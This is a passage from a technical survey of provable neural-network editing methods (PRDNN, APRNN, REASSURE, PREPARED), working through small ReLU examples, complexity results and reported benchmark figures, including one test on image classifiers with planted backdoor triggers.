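| x = 1, from the right | −0.8 ≤ −1 − Δ2 + Δ3 + Δ4 ≤ −0.4 |
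| x = 1.5 | −0.8 ≤ −1 − 1.5Δ2 + 1.5Δ3 + Δ4 ≤ −0.4 |

Sotoudeh and Thakur print the third condition without Δ3 and Δ4, which makes it identical to the second. This is a slip, because h2 is active to the right of 1. It doesn't affect their answer, because both terms are zero there. But Δ2 = −0.2, Δ3 = −2 and Δ4 = 3 also satisfy the printed conditions, and with that edit the network outputs 0.2 just to the right of x = 1, far outside Q.

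The first condition requires Δ2 ≥ −0.2 and the second Δ2 ≤ −0.2, so Δ2 = −0.2. The other two changes can stay at zero. This is the single-weight edit of the first section, and since Δ3 + Δ4 = 0 it has no jump.

No edit to this layer of the decoupled network could have any slack at x = 0.5 or at x = 1 approached from the left. In an ordinary network, the bias change from the first section does have slack, because it moves the border of h2 from 1 to 0.75. PRDNN can't find that edit because it holds the border at 1. So when PRDNN proves that a layer has no valid edit, the proof covers only edits to the value channel of a decoupled network, and the same layer of the ordinary network may still have a valid edit.

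### Asking for an exact value

The same reduction works for equality. If the designed function g is affine on each piece, then N' − g is too, so it is zero throughout a piece if it is zero at every corner. The editor only has to replace the inequalities with equations. For g equal to 0.8 times the old response, the solution is Δ2 = Δ3 = −0.2 and Δ4 = 0.2. The edited network then equals g at every point of P, with no jump.

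Suppose instead that the output should be exactly −0.6 on all of [0.5, 1.5]. At x = 0.5, the equation −0.5 − 0.5Δ2 = −0.6 gives Δ2 = 0.2. At x = 1, approached from the left, −1 − Δ2 = −0.6 gives Δ2 = −0.4. Δ2 cannot take both values, so the linear program has no solution.

How close can the layer get? On an interval [a, b] inside [0, 1] only h1 is active, so the output is −sx, where s = 1 + Δ2 is the new weight. Let the target be a constant −c, with c positive. The error is largest at the ends of the interval, where it is |c − sa| and |sb − c|. Raising s shrinks the first and enlarges the second, so the best choice makes them equal:

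c − sa = sb − c, which gives s = 2c/(a + b)

Putting this back into either error gives the narrowest tolerance,

w = c(b − a)/(b + a)

For a target of −0.6 the results are:

| Interval | Weight into h1 | Output on the interval | Narrowest tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 only | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
| [0.9, 1] | 0.63 | −0.57 to −0.63 | 0.03 |
| [0.5, 1] | 0.8 | −0.4 to −0.8 | 0.2 |
| [0, 1] | 1.2 | 0 to −1.2 | 0.6 |

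A single point can have an exact value, but each widening of the interval increases the smallest achievable tolerance. On [0, 1] the tolerance is as large as the target, because the output at x = 0 is always 0. The third row shows that Q = [−0.8, −0.4], used in the region edit above, is the narrowest band around −0.6 that can contain this layer's outputs on [0.5, 1].

The formula depends on which parameters the editor may change. If h1 had a bias in the value channel, the editor could set its weight to 0 and its bias to 0.6, making the output exactly −0.6 on the whole piece. In general, an affine piece with n inputs imposes n + 1 independent equations per output. A layer with many weights can satisfy many of these equations, but every additional piece that the region crosses adds more.

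For a larger network, the linear program can find the narrowest tolerance. The editor adds an unknown t, requires N'(v) to lie within t of g(v) at each corner v, and minimises t. A minimum of zero means that exact equality is possible. However, common solvers work in floating point and accept small constraint violations, typically around one in a million, so a reported zero may not be exact. An editor who wants a bound can ask for a slightly narrower one to absorb these violations, but establishing exact equality requires exact rational arithmetic.

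### What PRDNN achieved in 2021

On SqueezeNet, the damage from an edit depended heavily on the layer edited. The edits that corrected all 752 photographs lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs of the same nine classes by 5.3 points in the best layer and 58.8 in the worst. Fine-tuning lowered it by 13.4 or 15.4 points, depending on its settings. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that editing later layers generally did less damage, but the linear program does not predict this damage, since each edit was the smallest possible in its own layer. The best edit took eight and a half minutes, compared with 82 to 153 minutes for fine-tuning, but finding it by trying every layer took over four hours.

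For the foggy digits, the network's linear regions divided the 100 lines from clean to foggy images into about 80 pieces each. Each piece has two ends, which gave 16,024 corners in total. Finding the corners took one second. Solving the linear program for the second layer took more than ten minutes, while the whole edit took 18 seconds in the last layer, which has fewer weights. The last-layer edit raised accuracy on other foggy digits by 46.0 points, slightly more than the second-layer edit, but lowered accuracy on clean digits by 5.9 points, compared with 2.4 for the second-layer edit.

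The edit to the aircraft network covered ten flat slices of the input space, with more than 150,000 corners. The linear program had a solution only for the last layer. The strongest alternative was a form of fine-tuning that changed a single layer, penalised large changes and stopped early. Applied to either of the last two layers, it corrected all 5,466 of the rule violations that Sotoudeh and Thakur had held back for testing, while the proved edit left 290 uncorrected. It broke fewer than 1% of the correct answers and finished within three seconds. But it made between 10 and 50 errors on the points sampled from the ten slices, where the original network had made only three. On this evidence, fine-tuning did better outside the slices but lacked the proved edit's guarantee of correctness on them.

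### Keeping the architecture

The second copy slows the network down and makes it incompatible with tools built for ordinary networks. In *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023) found that a small digit classifier took 0.35 seconds to process 10,000 images in decoupled form, compared with 0.2 seconds in its original form. Their method, APRNN, instead changes the weights of the ordinary network and prevents the units from switching inside the region.

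The method first picks a reference point in the region and notes which units are active there. For every unit, it requires the weighted sum at each corner of the region to be on the same side of zero as at the reference point. In the first layer, the weighted sum is an affine function of the input, so if it has the right sign at all the corners, it has that sign everywhere between them. No first-layer unit switches inside the region, so the sums in the second layer are affine there too, and the argument repeats through the network. The whole region therefore lies inside one linear region of the edited network, so checking the corners is enough, and the method doesn't need to list the linear regions of the original network.

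Any solution to these conditions satisfies the specification, but the conditions exclude valid edits that leave a kink inside the region. The conditions are linear as long as weights change in only one layer at a time. Biases can change in that layer and all later ones, because unknown biases are multiplied only by fixed weights.

This method can do what was impossible for the decoupled network. Let the same three parameters of the two-unit network vary, with w1 and w2 for the weights into h1 and h2 and b for the bias of h2, and require both units to be active on all of [0.5, 1.5]. The output there is (w2 − w1)x + b. It equals −0.6 throughout if w1 = w2 and b = −0.6, and h2 is active at x = 0.5 if w2 is at least 1.2. So the network

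N'(x) = −ReLU(1.2x) + ReLU(1.2x − 0.6)

equals −0.6 at every point of P. The border of h2 has moved from 1 to 0.5, the left edge of the region. The new value also spreads beyond the region, since the output is now −0.6 for every x above 1.5, where it used to be −1.

The choice of pattern is decisive here. If the editor requires h2 to be off on P instead, the output is −w1x and the tolerance formula applies again, with a = 0.5 and b = 1.5. The best possible tolerance is then 0.3. (APRNN would also let the other biases change, which gives it more room than this comparison allows.)

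A large input region rarely lies within one linear region of a deep network at the start, so Tao and colleagues work through the layers in groups. For each group, they solve a linear program that moves the borders between linear regions out of the input region while keeping the outputs at its corners close to the original ones. A final linear program imposes the specification. In their example, the input region is the interval from 1.5 to 3 and the network has a kink at x = 2. The first program moves the kink to x = 3, the end of the interval, and the second sets the outputs.

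APRNN is sound but incomplete. If it fails, the chosen pattern and layers have no solution, but another reference point may work. Tao and colleagues give an example with inputs 2.5, 3 and 3.5, whose outputs must be at most 0.4, at least 0.5 and at most 0.5, respectively. No affine function can meet these constraints, because its value at the middle input is the average of the other two, which is at most 0.45. PRDNN fails here because all three inputs lie in one linear region and it can't separate them. APRNN succeeds when it assigns the inputs different reference points.

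### What APRNN achieved in 2023

The new method handled much larger networks. Tao and colleagues corrected 50 misclassified photographs in ResNet152, which has 60 million parameters, and 50 in VGG19, which has 144 million. Each edit took about an hour or less and lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by at most 1.3 points. PRDNN ran out of memory on both.

For a finite list of inputs, a simple baseline is a lookup table that overrides the network's answers. It gives the same guarantee as these edits in under a second and has no side effects, but it can't improve answers to similar inputs. On a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 units, correcting 100 foggy digits with APRNN raised accuracy on other foggy digits by 31.5 points and lowered accuracy on clean digits by 1.3 points. PRDNN raised foggy-digit accuracy by 23.3 points and lowered clean-digit accuracy by 2.1 points.

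Tao and colleagues also corrected regions with 784 dimensions. They took five foggy images of the digit eight, rotated each to seven angles between −30° and 30°, and required every weighted average of the seven images to be classified as an eight. The edit took 59 seconds. The proof doesn't cover intermediate rotations, because a weighted average of two rotated images looks different from the digit at an angle in between. They tested those rotations in steps of one degree, and accuracy rose from 35.8% to 99.3%.

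The strongest result is for the aircraft network, where PRDNN had proved one rule on ten flat slices. Tao and colleagues covered the full five-dimensional input regions of all five safety rules that apply to the network. They cut these regions into 230 boxes and each box into 120 simplices, the five-dimensional counterparts of triangles, and made the network affine on each of the 27,600 pieces. The edit took 102 seconds, and the edited network provably obeys all five rules wherever they apply. They report no other measurements for this edit, such as how the network's advisories otherwise changed.

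An earlier edit of the same network suggests why that matters. It covered only 24 small boxes and required a single advisory within each. It corrected all 169,625 violations found elsewhere, but introduced new ones at about 1.7 million (0.6%) of some 284 million test inputs that had been safe.

The method needs activation functions with straight sections, such as the two in ReLU. Hardswish, which some image networks for phones use, is curved between −3 and 3 and straight outside that range, so APRNN moves every weighted sum out of the curved part. This changes the network drastically. Correcting 100 foggy digits lowered accuracy on clean digits by 25 percentage points in a Hardswish network and by 42 in a GELU network. GELU has no exactly straight section, so the proof for regions doesn't apply to it, although anyone can check a finite list of inputs by running the edited network on them.

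### What enumeration costs

PRDNN's cost grows with the number of linear regions inside P, which in the worst case doubles with each unit. Typical networks have far fewer. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, proved that along a line the average number is proportional to the number of units, and that exponential growth requires very special weights. They extended the analysis to more dimensions in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019). Their bounds hold for networks with random starting weights, and they expect them to hold approximately during training. From this work Sotoudeh and Thakur take the estimate that a network with m units has on the order of

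mⁿ

linear regions in an n-dimensional polytope. For the 300 units of an aircraft network that is 300 regions on a line and 90,000 on a flat slice, but 2.4 trillion in the full five dimensions. This is why they settled for slices: in 2021 the available programs could list the regions of such a network in two dimensions at most.

APRNN replaces the count of linear regions with a count of corners. A region with few corners is cheap in any number of dimensions, as the rotated eights show, with seven corners each in 784 dimensions. A box is expensive, because a box in d dimensions has

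2ᵈ

corners. That is 32 for the aircraft network and 65,536 in 16 dimensions. For a digit image in which every pixel may vary a little, the standard test of robustness, it is 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶. Cutting the box into simplices doesn't help. Each simplex has only d + 1 corners, but the method that gave 120 simplices in five dimensions gives about 21 trillion in 16.

Sixteen dimensions was the practical limit. In 2023, Tao and colleagues let 16 pixels of a digit vary, and the edit took 13,193 seconds, or more than three and a half hours. The linear program needs one inequality per unit at each corner of the region, and each inequality needs a coefficient for every weight into that unit. A 16-dimensional region has 65,536 corners, so a single layer of 100 units fed by another 100 requires 65,536 × 100 × 101 coefficients, or about 660 million. In 2025, Ma and colleagues put the whole program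 at over a billion coefficients, with more than 10,000 seconds of solving time and 200 GB of memory.

Ma and colleagues also repeated the experiment 20 times. One attempt had no solution and one ran out of memory. The largest loss of accuracy on ordinary digits was 20.1 points, compared with less than 0.5 in Tao and colleagues' tests, so the side effects vary more than the first tests suggested. APRNN succeeded with eight of 36 aircraft networks that broke one of the safety rules, even though Ma and colleagues had split the input space into more than 500 parts for it.

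Edits at separate points avoid the corners but can do even more damage. Ma and colleagues tested PRDNN and APRNN on networks with a backdoor, a trigger pattern planted during training that makes the network misclassify any image containing it. They required correct answers on 50 such images. In the mildest case, the edits lowered accuracy on normal images by about 0.1 percentage points. In a network that reads traffic signs, that accuracy fell from 97.6% to 8.4% with PRDNN and to 5.4% with APRNN, even though both edited networks provably classified all 50 images correctly.

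Ma and colleagues built a competing method, so they have a reason to choose hard cases. However, the growth in the number of corners follows from geometry and doesn't depend on their tests. Their method bounds the output over a whole box at once, so it doesn't need to list corners or linear regions.

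## Adding a patch that acts on one region

PRDNN and APRNN change weights that also help compute the output for many inputs outside the specification, so an edit can correct 50 traffic signs and ruin the classification of almost all the others. REASSURE, the method of Fu and Li, leaves all the trained weights unchanged. It builds a small extra network, the patch, and adds the patch's output to the original network's. The patch's output is a correction inside one linear region and zero a short distance beyond it. When a specification covers several inputs or regions, the method achieves less than Fu and Li claimed, but their guarantee of locality has held up.

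### The faulty region and its correction

Fu and Li explain the method with a network of two inputs and two hidden units,

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) + ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)

whose output should lie between 0 and 2 whenever both inputs lie between 0 and 1. At (0.9, 0.9) the units contribute 1.7 and 0.9, so the output is 2.6.

To find the linear region around this input, the editor runs the network once and notes which units are active. Within the region, each active unit's weighted sum must be at least zero and each inactive unit's at most zero. In a deeper network, the later sums are also affine in the input as long as the earlier units stay active or inactive as they were in that run, so a single run yields one linear inequality per hidden unit. Here both units are active, so the region A is the part of the square where x₁ + 2x₂ ≥ 1 and 2x₁ ≥ x₂, which is 55% of the square. On A the network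 computes 3x₁ + x₂ − 1.

The next step is to find an affine correction p(x) = c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + d that brings the output into the allowed range on all of A. Since f + p is affine there, it is enough to check the corners. A linear program minimises H under these conditions at each corner v:

0 ≤ f(v) + p(v) ≤ 2 and −H ≤ p(v) ≤ H

A solution always exists if one set of allowed outputs applies to the whole region. The editor can pick any allowed output q and set p = q − f, which is affine on A and makes the output constant. The linear program instead minimizes H, the largest value of the correction.

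The correction that Fu and Li print for their example is −x₁/2 − x₂/2. It lowers the output at (0.9, 0.9) from 2.6 to 1.7, but it breaks the specification at one corner:

| Corner of A | Old output | With −x₁/2 − x₂/2 | With −x₁/2 − x₂ + 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.4) | 0 | −0.3 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| (0.5, 1) | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

With the printed correction, the output is negative on a small triangle next to (0.2, 0.4) that covers about 2.6% of the region. The linear program would reject that correction, so the error is in the example rather than the method. The correction in the last column satisfies every condition, and its largest change is also 1. No correction can have a smaller largest change, because the output at (1, 1) must fall from 3 to 2. The calculations below use the valid correction, which gives 1.75 at (0.9, 0.9).

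A region in many dimensions can have far too many corners to list. Fu and Li avoid listing them when the specification sets lower and upper limits on independent combinations of the outputs, as in classification. With a single output, two linear programs over the region are enough to find the lowest and highest old outputs, here 0 and 3. The editor then rescales that range to fit the allowed one. In the example, this multiplies the output by 2/3, which again changes it by at most 1.

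### Switching the correction off

On its own, the correction would change the output almost everywhere. At (0, 0), for example, it would add 0.5. REASSURE therefore also uses a support network g, which equals 1 on A and falls to 0 just outside it.

Fu and Li build g from one ramp for each inequality. Let sᵢ be the slack in inequality i, which is positive when x satisfies the inequality with room to spare and negative when x violates it. The ramp is

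r(sᵢ) = ReLU(γsᵢ + 1) − ReLU(γsᵢ)

It equals 1 when sᵢ ≥ 0, equals 0 when sᵢ ≤ −1/γ, and rises in a straight line between the two. The user chooses γ. With m inequalities, the support network is

g(x) = ReLU(r(s₁) + … + r(sₘ) − m + 1)

Inside A, all m ramps equal 1, so g is 1. If x violates any inequality by 1/γ or more, the ramps sum to at most m − 1, so g is 0.

The obvious way to combine the two parts would be to multiply p by g, but a ReLU network can't compute that product, because the product of two affine functions is quadratic. REASSURE instead pulls the correction towards zero as g falls:

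h(x) = ReLU(p(x) − K(1 − g(x))) − ReLU(−p(x) − K(1 − g(x)))

K is a constant at least as large as |p| everywhere in the input domain. Where g = 1, the formula reduces to ReLU(p) − ReLU(−p), which equals p. Where g = 0, neither ReLU receives a positive input, so h is 0. Where g is between 0 and 1, h is the correction p moved towards zero by K(1 − g), or 0 if |p| is no larger than K(1 − g).

The edited network N' = f + h equals f + p on A, and it equals f wherever at least one of the inequalities defining A fails by 1/γ or more. In the band between these regions, N' generally equals neither f nor f + p. This band is unavoidable because N' is continuous, unless p is zero on the border of A.

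At the point (0.4, 0.84), just outside A, 2x₁ − x₂ is −0.04. With γ = 10, one ramp drops to 0.6 and the other three stay at 1, so g = 0.6. The old output is 1.08, and the full correction of −0.54 would reduce it to 0.54. With K = 1, the formula moves the correction towards zero by 0.4, to −0.14, so the output is 0.94.

The band ends where x₂ exceeds 2x₁ by 0.1. This is 0.1/√5, or about 0.045, from the border, because the slack changes by √5 per unit of distance. The same γ therefore produces bands of different widths along different sides of a region.

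### Several regions

If two faulty regions are far enough apart, the editor can add a separate patch for each. If the regions share a border, adding both patches would apply both corrections in full there, so Fu and Li combine the patches in a fixed order. For two regions, the network first applies p₁ on both and then adds p₂ − p₁ on the second alone, which gives a total of p₁ on the first region and p₂ on the second. For more regions, the formula continues in the same way, using the largest of the remaining support functions as the support for their union.

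The correction that comes last takes full effect on a shared border, which matters if the two regions have different specifications. Suppose a network with one input outputs −1 on two neighbouring linear regions, [0, 1] and [1, 2], but its output should lie between 1 and 2 on the first and between 0 and 1 on the second. The smallest corrections add 2 on the first region and 1 on the second.

If the editor stitches the regions from left to right, the output at x = 1 is 0, which the first specification forbids. Moving left from that point, the output climbs from 0 to 1 across the second patch's band, so it breaks the first specification there too. Stitching from right to left works because the output at x = 1 is then 1, which both specifications allow, and it falls to 0 inside the second region, where 0 is also allowed. The formula uses the regions in the order given, and a larger γ would narrow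 the faulty strip but not remove it.

### Which theorems survive

Fu and Li presented REASSURE as sound and complete. They also proved the locality result described in the first section, which holds once γ is large enough. By their minimality theorem, no edit that meets the specification and keeps the network affine on the region has a smaller maximum change in output than the patch.

In 2023 Tao and colleagues showed that soundness and completeness both fail in general. Their counterexample is the previous section's specification for the inputs 2.5, 3 and 3.5, which no affine function can meet. The network outputs 0.5 for every x from 2 upward, so all three inputs lie in one linear region. Only the first is faulty, because the limit there is 0.4. Any affine correction would leave the output affine on that region, so it could not meet the specification.

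A valid edit still exists, so REASSURE is not complete. APRNN finds one, and a narrow tent function that subtracts 0.1 at 2.5 and nothing at 3 or 3.5 would also work. The failure of soundness is more serious for a user, because the REASSURE program doesn't detect the conflict and returns a network that violates the specification instead of reporting that it can't solve the problem.

Tao and colleagues describe two more ways soundness can fail. If two input polytopes with different specifications cross the same faulty linear region, REASSURE builds a patch for each, and the patches overlap. The repaired network can also produce wrong outputs on the border between neighbouring faulty regions with different specifications, as in the stitching example.

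The counterexample leaves much of the theory intact. In their abstract, Fu and Li promise a patch "for any buggy input", and Tao and colleagues agree that the method is complete for a single faulty input. A single region with a single set of allowed outputs is also safe, since the correction q − f always exists there. Tao and colleagues accept the locality guarantee too, and their objections don't affect the minimality theorem, which concerns one region at a time. The three-input problem is easy to fix once someone notices the conflict. A support network can represent any polytope, so an editor could split the region at a point between 2.5 and 3 and patch only the left part.

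Later papers disagree on whether the method is sound and complete. Tao and Thakur (2024), in *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation*, call it unsound and incomplete. *PRUNE* (2025), which uses patches to make a network forget chosen data, says it has soundness and completeness guarantees.

### Small changes in weights and small changes in outputs

REASSURE, PRDNN and APRNN all look for the smallest change that works, but they measure size differently. PRDNN minimises the change in the weights. APRNN minimises a combination of the changes in the weights and in the outputs at the specified corners. REASSURE minimises the largest change in the output, however many new weights that takes.

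The last measure doesn't capture how much of the input space an edit affects, as the two-input example shows. Lowering the first unit's outgoing weight from 1 to 0.5 would also meet the whole specification, and on A it has exactly the same effect as the patch. The largest change anywhere in the square is 1 for both edits, so the minimality theorem doesn't distinguish them. But the weight edit changes the output wherever the first unit is active, which is 75% of the square, while the patch changes it only on A and a strip covering at most another 3%. At (0, 1), for example, the weight edit lowers a correct output from 1 to 0.5, while the patch leaves it at 1. Outside the square, the weight edit's effect grows without limit. The patch is local because of the support network, and a small H would not have made it so.

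Inside the region, a patch is much less selective. The old output exceeded 2 only on the triangle with corners (1, 0), (1, 1) and (2/3, 1), about 30% of A. The patch also changes the output on nearly all of the remaining 70%, where it was already correct, because an affine correction can't bend at the triangle's edge. *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair* (2023) reports this problem in controllers for assistive devices. REASSURE enforced the constraints in the regions it edited, but the controller performed significantly worse there. The rival method in that paper behaved better in those regions but guarantees the constraints only at the sampled inputs it edits. The paper also reports that REASSURE can't handle conditional constraints.

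*Neural network editing*, a doctoral thesis by Fu (2024), develops a method for each measure. One is REASSURE, and the other is for global robustness and individual fairness, which a network can violate in many places at once. Any violation of global robustness involves a large gradient, so this method looks for linear regions where the output changes steeply, then computes the smallest weight change that provably repairs them.

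### The experiments

Fu and Li's main test of whole regions used HCAS, a simplified relative of the ACAS Xu aircraft system. One HCAS network had 87 linear regions that broke a safety rule, and Fu and Li edited them with both REASSURE and PRDNN. REASSURE made a smaller share of previously correct regions faulty and preserved overall accuracy better, as its locality guarantee would suggest.

Locality also limits the benefit of patching the 100 misread handwritten digits. If no other test digit lies in a patched region or its band, the whole gain in test accuracy comes from those 100 digits, and it is no larger than the gain from retraining.

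Tao and colleagues tested whether patches help with similar inputs. They corrected 100 foggy digits in three classifiers and measured accuracy on 9,000 other foggy digits. APRNN raised it by 19 to 32 points. REASSURE didn't raise it, but didn't lower accuracy on clean digits, so on both measures it matched a lookup table. A linear region among 784-pixel images is evidently too small to contain a second digit from the test set, even though a patch covers infinitely many images, which Fu and Li present as automatic generalisation.

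The patches also took longer to build:

| Classifier | REASSURE | APRNN | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, 100 units wide | 490 s | 5 s | under 1 s |
| 9 layers, 100 units wide | 1,503 s | 92 s | under 1 s |
| 9 layers, 200 units wide | 15,356 s | 372 s | under 1 s |

For large images, Fu and Li split the network into an early part that turns the image into features and a later part that classifies them. They patch a linear region of the later part, because a patch over the pixels could need a very large number of coefficients. They tested this on a version of AlexNet, an image classifier with about 650,000 units. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, and an inequality over it needs a coefficient for each. With one inequality per unit, a single patch over the pixels could need almost 100 billion coefficients before any simplification.

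Patching the later part of the network still corrects the faulty photograph, but the patch is now local to a region of features rather than a region of images. The early part can map very different images to nearby features, so an image that looks nothing like the faulty one may fall inside the patched region and receive the correction too. The minimality theorem likewise applies only to the features that the later part takes as input.

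### The cost of each patch

A patch has to store the inequalities that define its region, so its size depends on how many are needed. An HCAS network has 125 hidden units and therefore 125 inequalities per region, but most are redundant because the others imply them. Fu and Li removed the redundant ones and kept an average of 3.28 per region, which reduced each patch to 66 new parameters. The original network has about 3,000. 87 patches add roughly 5,700 parameters, while PRDNN adds about 3,000 however many regions it edits.

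Tao and colleagues calculated a much higher cost for digit classifiers. With n inputs, k outputs and u hidden units in total, each patch adds

(n + 1)(k + u) + 1

parameters. For the smallest of their classifiers this is 785 × 210 + 1 = 164,851, almost twice the 89,610 parameters of the network itself. Their formula keeps an inequality for every hidden unit, so removing redundant ones would lower the count, though by how much depends on the regions.

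Patches also slow the network down, because every input passes through every patch. When Tao and colleagues patched 500 regions sampled from the rotated eights, the classifier grew 2,117-fold, from 150,210 parameters to about 318 million. Classifying a single image then took one minute and 8 GB of graphics memory. Building the 500 patches took 9,958 seconds, compared with 88 seconds for APRNN on the same points, and an attempt to patch 3,187 two-dimensional regions hadn't finished after a day.

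These 500 patches still didn't cover the whole specification, which included every weighted average of the rotated images. To cover it, an editor would have to list all the faulty linear regions inside it, which the REASSURE program cannot do. The method is therefore practical for a few faulty inputs, or for small networks whose faulty regions another program can list.

Later patching methods are designed to cover more inputs with each patch. *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) assigns patches to boxes around known images instead of to linear regions, and trains each patch instead of solving for it. An adversarial image outside all of these boxes may receive an unsuitable patch, which can make the edited network perform worse.

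A patch can also make the network harder to verify. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) used REASSURE on a ReLU controller after the verifier NCubeV located the unsafe regions. The patch added 2,350 parameters and changed the controller's behaviour less than the other repairs did, partly because this controller was safer to begin with. But NCubeV doesn't support the patched network's architecture, so it couldn't certify that the controller was safe when running in a loop with the system it controls.

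## Bounding the output instead of enumerating the pieces

PRDNN, APRNN and REASSURE handle pieces or corners of the input region exactly, and become impractical when there are too many. Newer editors calculate limits on the output that hold over the whole region, then search for weights that bring those limits inside the allowed set. The limits are usually wider than the true range of outputs, so these editors can miss valid edits, but the amount of computation no longer doubles with every input dimension.

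### How hard exact editing is

Verification is the question of whether every input in P has an allowed output. Editing puts a second question in front of it:

is there a θ such that, for all x in P, N(x; θ) lies in Q?

Wurm studies a version of the editing problem in which at most k parameters may change. When k = 0, this is ordinary verification, so editing is at least as hard as verification. Verifying ReLU networks is co-NP-complete, so one bad input is enough to refute a false claim, but there may be no short proof of a true one.

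How much harder editing can get depends on which values the weights can take. If they come from a finite grid of fractions, Wurm proves that editing lies in the class Σ₂ᵖ, one level above NP and co-NP. A machine could solve any problem in this class quickly if it could guess a solution and then consult a perfect verifier. If the weights can be any real numbers, Wurm proves only that editing lies in ∃∀ℝ, the class of problems that ask whether there are real numbers such that, for all other real numbers, certain polynomial conditions hold. Wurm conjectures that editing is complete for the corresponding class in each case, meaning as hard as any problem in it, but has proved only that it is no harder.

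The polynomials appear because unknown weights multiply unknown activations, and another of Wurm's theorems shows that this product alone makes the problem hard. The usual verification questions are easy for a network with no activation function. But if each weight may lie anywhere in a small range, deciding whether some input and some choice of weights give a forbidden output is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This holds even if the ranges shrink as the network grows, so allowing only tiny edits is unlikely to make the problem easy.

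Many editors search over real-valued weights and round the result. Since the grid and the real numbers lead to different classes, Wurm argues that a tool should state which problem it solves.

Exact solvers are slow in practice too. Tao and Thakur report that DeepSaDe, which uses an exact solver during training and only for the last layer, can take 500 times as long as training that merely penalises violations. The alternative is a relaxation, a condition that is easier to check and implies the desired one.

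### Limits written in terms of the new weights

Interval analysis bounds each unit's output in turn, but it works only with known weights. PREPARED (Tao and Thakur, 2024) expresses the same bounds as linear constraints on weights that are still unknown, so a linear program can solve for the weights and bounds together.

Take a single unit y = ReLU(wx + b) with w = 1 and b = 0, and let x range from −1 to 2. The output reaches 2, but the specification requires y ≤ 1. For any fixed w, the product wx is largest at one end of the input interval, where it equals −w or 2w. A number v is therefore an upper limit on wx exactly when

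v ≥ −w and v ≥ 2w

This works whatever the sign of w. The weighted sum is then at most v + b, and a number u is an upper limit on the output when

u ≥ v + b and u ≥ 0

The specification adds u ≤ 1. All five conditions are linear in w, b, v and u, and together they imply 2w + b ≤ 1 and −w + b ≤ 1.

Suppose the editor minimises the larger of the two parameter changes. If both parameters fall by t, the first condition becomes 2(1 − t) − t ≤ 1, so the smallest t is 1/3. The new unit is ReLU(2x/3 − 1/3), which reaches exactly 1 at x = 2. Minimising the sum of the changes would instead give w = 1/2 and b = 0. The relaxation introduces no error here, because the limits are exact for a single unit. But the first edit also changes outputs that already met the requirement, such as the output at x = 0.5, which falls from 0.5 to 0.

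In a larger network, some of the limits stay exact and others do not:

| Part of the network | What may change | Quality of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Layers before the edited ones | Nothing | A standard bounding program calculates them once |
| First edited layer | Weights and biases | Exact for each weighted sum over a box |
| ReLU | Nothing | Exact from above, loose from below |
| Later layers | Biases only | Exact if the incoming values could vary independently |

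The ReLU is harder to bound from below than from above. Its upper limit has to be at least as large as the sum's upper limit *and* at least zero. Its lower limit only has to be no larger than the sum's lower limit *or* no larger than zero, and a linear program can't express "or". PREPARED therefore multiplies the sum's lower limit by a constant c between 0 and 1, which the editor picks in advance. The result is exact with c = 1 if the unit is active throughout the region, and with c = 0 if the unit is off somewhere in it. A bad choice of c still gives a valid limit, but a looser one. If the sum is never below 3, for example, c = 0 gives a lower limit of 0 instead of 3.

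The weights of later layers stay fixed because the ranges that reach those layers are unknown, and the product of an unknown weight and an unknown range isn't linear.

Tao and Thakur count 4mn + 2n constraints for the first edited layer, where m is the number of inputs and n the number of units. A layer of 100 units that takes a 784-pixel image as input needs 313,800 constraints, whereas a box in 784 dimensions has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners. PREPARED also has linear bounds for tanh, sigmoid and ELU, a smoothed relative of ReLU, so unlike APRNN it doesn't need activation functions with linear segments.

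Bounds that are exact for each layer can still be loose for the whole network. Suppose the output of the two-unit network N(x) = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) should stay between −0.8 and −0.4 for x from 0.5 to 1.5. Raising the second unit's bias from −1 to −0.8 is enough, because the output then falls from −0.5 to −0.8 and stays there. PREPARED's constraints rule out this edit because they put the first unit between 0.5 and 1.5 and the second between 0 and 0.7, which allows any output between −1.5 and 0.2. They don't account for the second unit rising with the first and cancelling its increase.

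The constraints allow the first unit's range to be at most 0.4 wide. With c = 0 for that unit, some parameter has to change by at least 0.44, and with c = 1 by at least 0.6, compared with 0.2 for the edit that the constraints reject. So even when a relaxation finds an edit, that edit can be larger than one it rejects, and larger edits may do more damage elsewhere.

Tao and Thakur prove that their linear program takes polynomial time. The proof doesn't cover specifications that accept more than one answer, such as either of two aircraft advisories. For those, PREPARED needs variables that can only be 0 or 1, which makes the program much harder to solve in the worst case.

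### Benchmarks, images and sentences

For comparison, Tao and Thakur built editors that change the network repeatedly until a verifier accepts it. One uses DL2, which trains the network with a penalty for violations, and another applies APRNN to the counterexamples found so far. The problems come from 12 of the 15 benchmarks in the 2022 verification contest.

| Task | PREPARED | DL2 with verifier | APRNN with verifier |
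|---|---|---|---|
| Fix one broken property (423 problems, 10 minutes each) | 423 | 185 | 117 |
| Meet all of a network's properties (66 problems, 1 hour each) | 62 | 45 | 48 |

PREPARED needed at most 45 seconds for any of the 423 problems. But the contest supplies no data for measuring accuracy, so these results don't show whether the edited networks were still useful. For instance, if a property requires one label throughout a region, an editor can satisfy it by raising that label's output bias until the network gives that label for every input.

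The image experiments do measure accuracy. A classifier with 17.2 million parameters had misclassified 50 foggy photographs from CIFAR10, a standard set of small colour images. The edit had to guarantee the right label for each photograph even if every pixel shifted by up to half a step on the 255-step brightness scale. The comparison also included SABR, a method that trains networks for this kind of robustness.

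| Method | Photographs with a proof | Accuracy on ordinary images (79.24% before) | Correct on 200 variants of the fog | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PREPARED | 50 of 50 | 75.25% | 189 | 88 s |
| DL2 with verifier | 50 of 50 | 73.59% | 197 | 4,780 s |
| SABR with verifier | 50 of 50 | 57.10% | 200 | 38 s |
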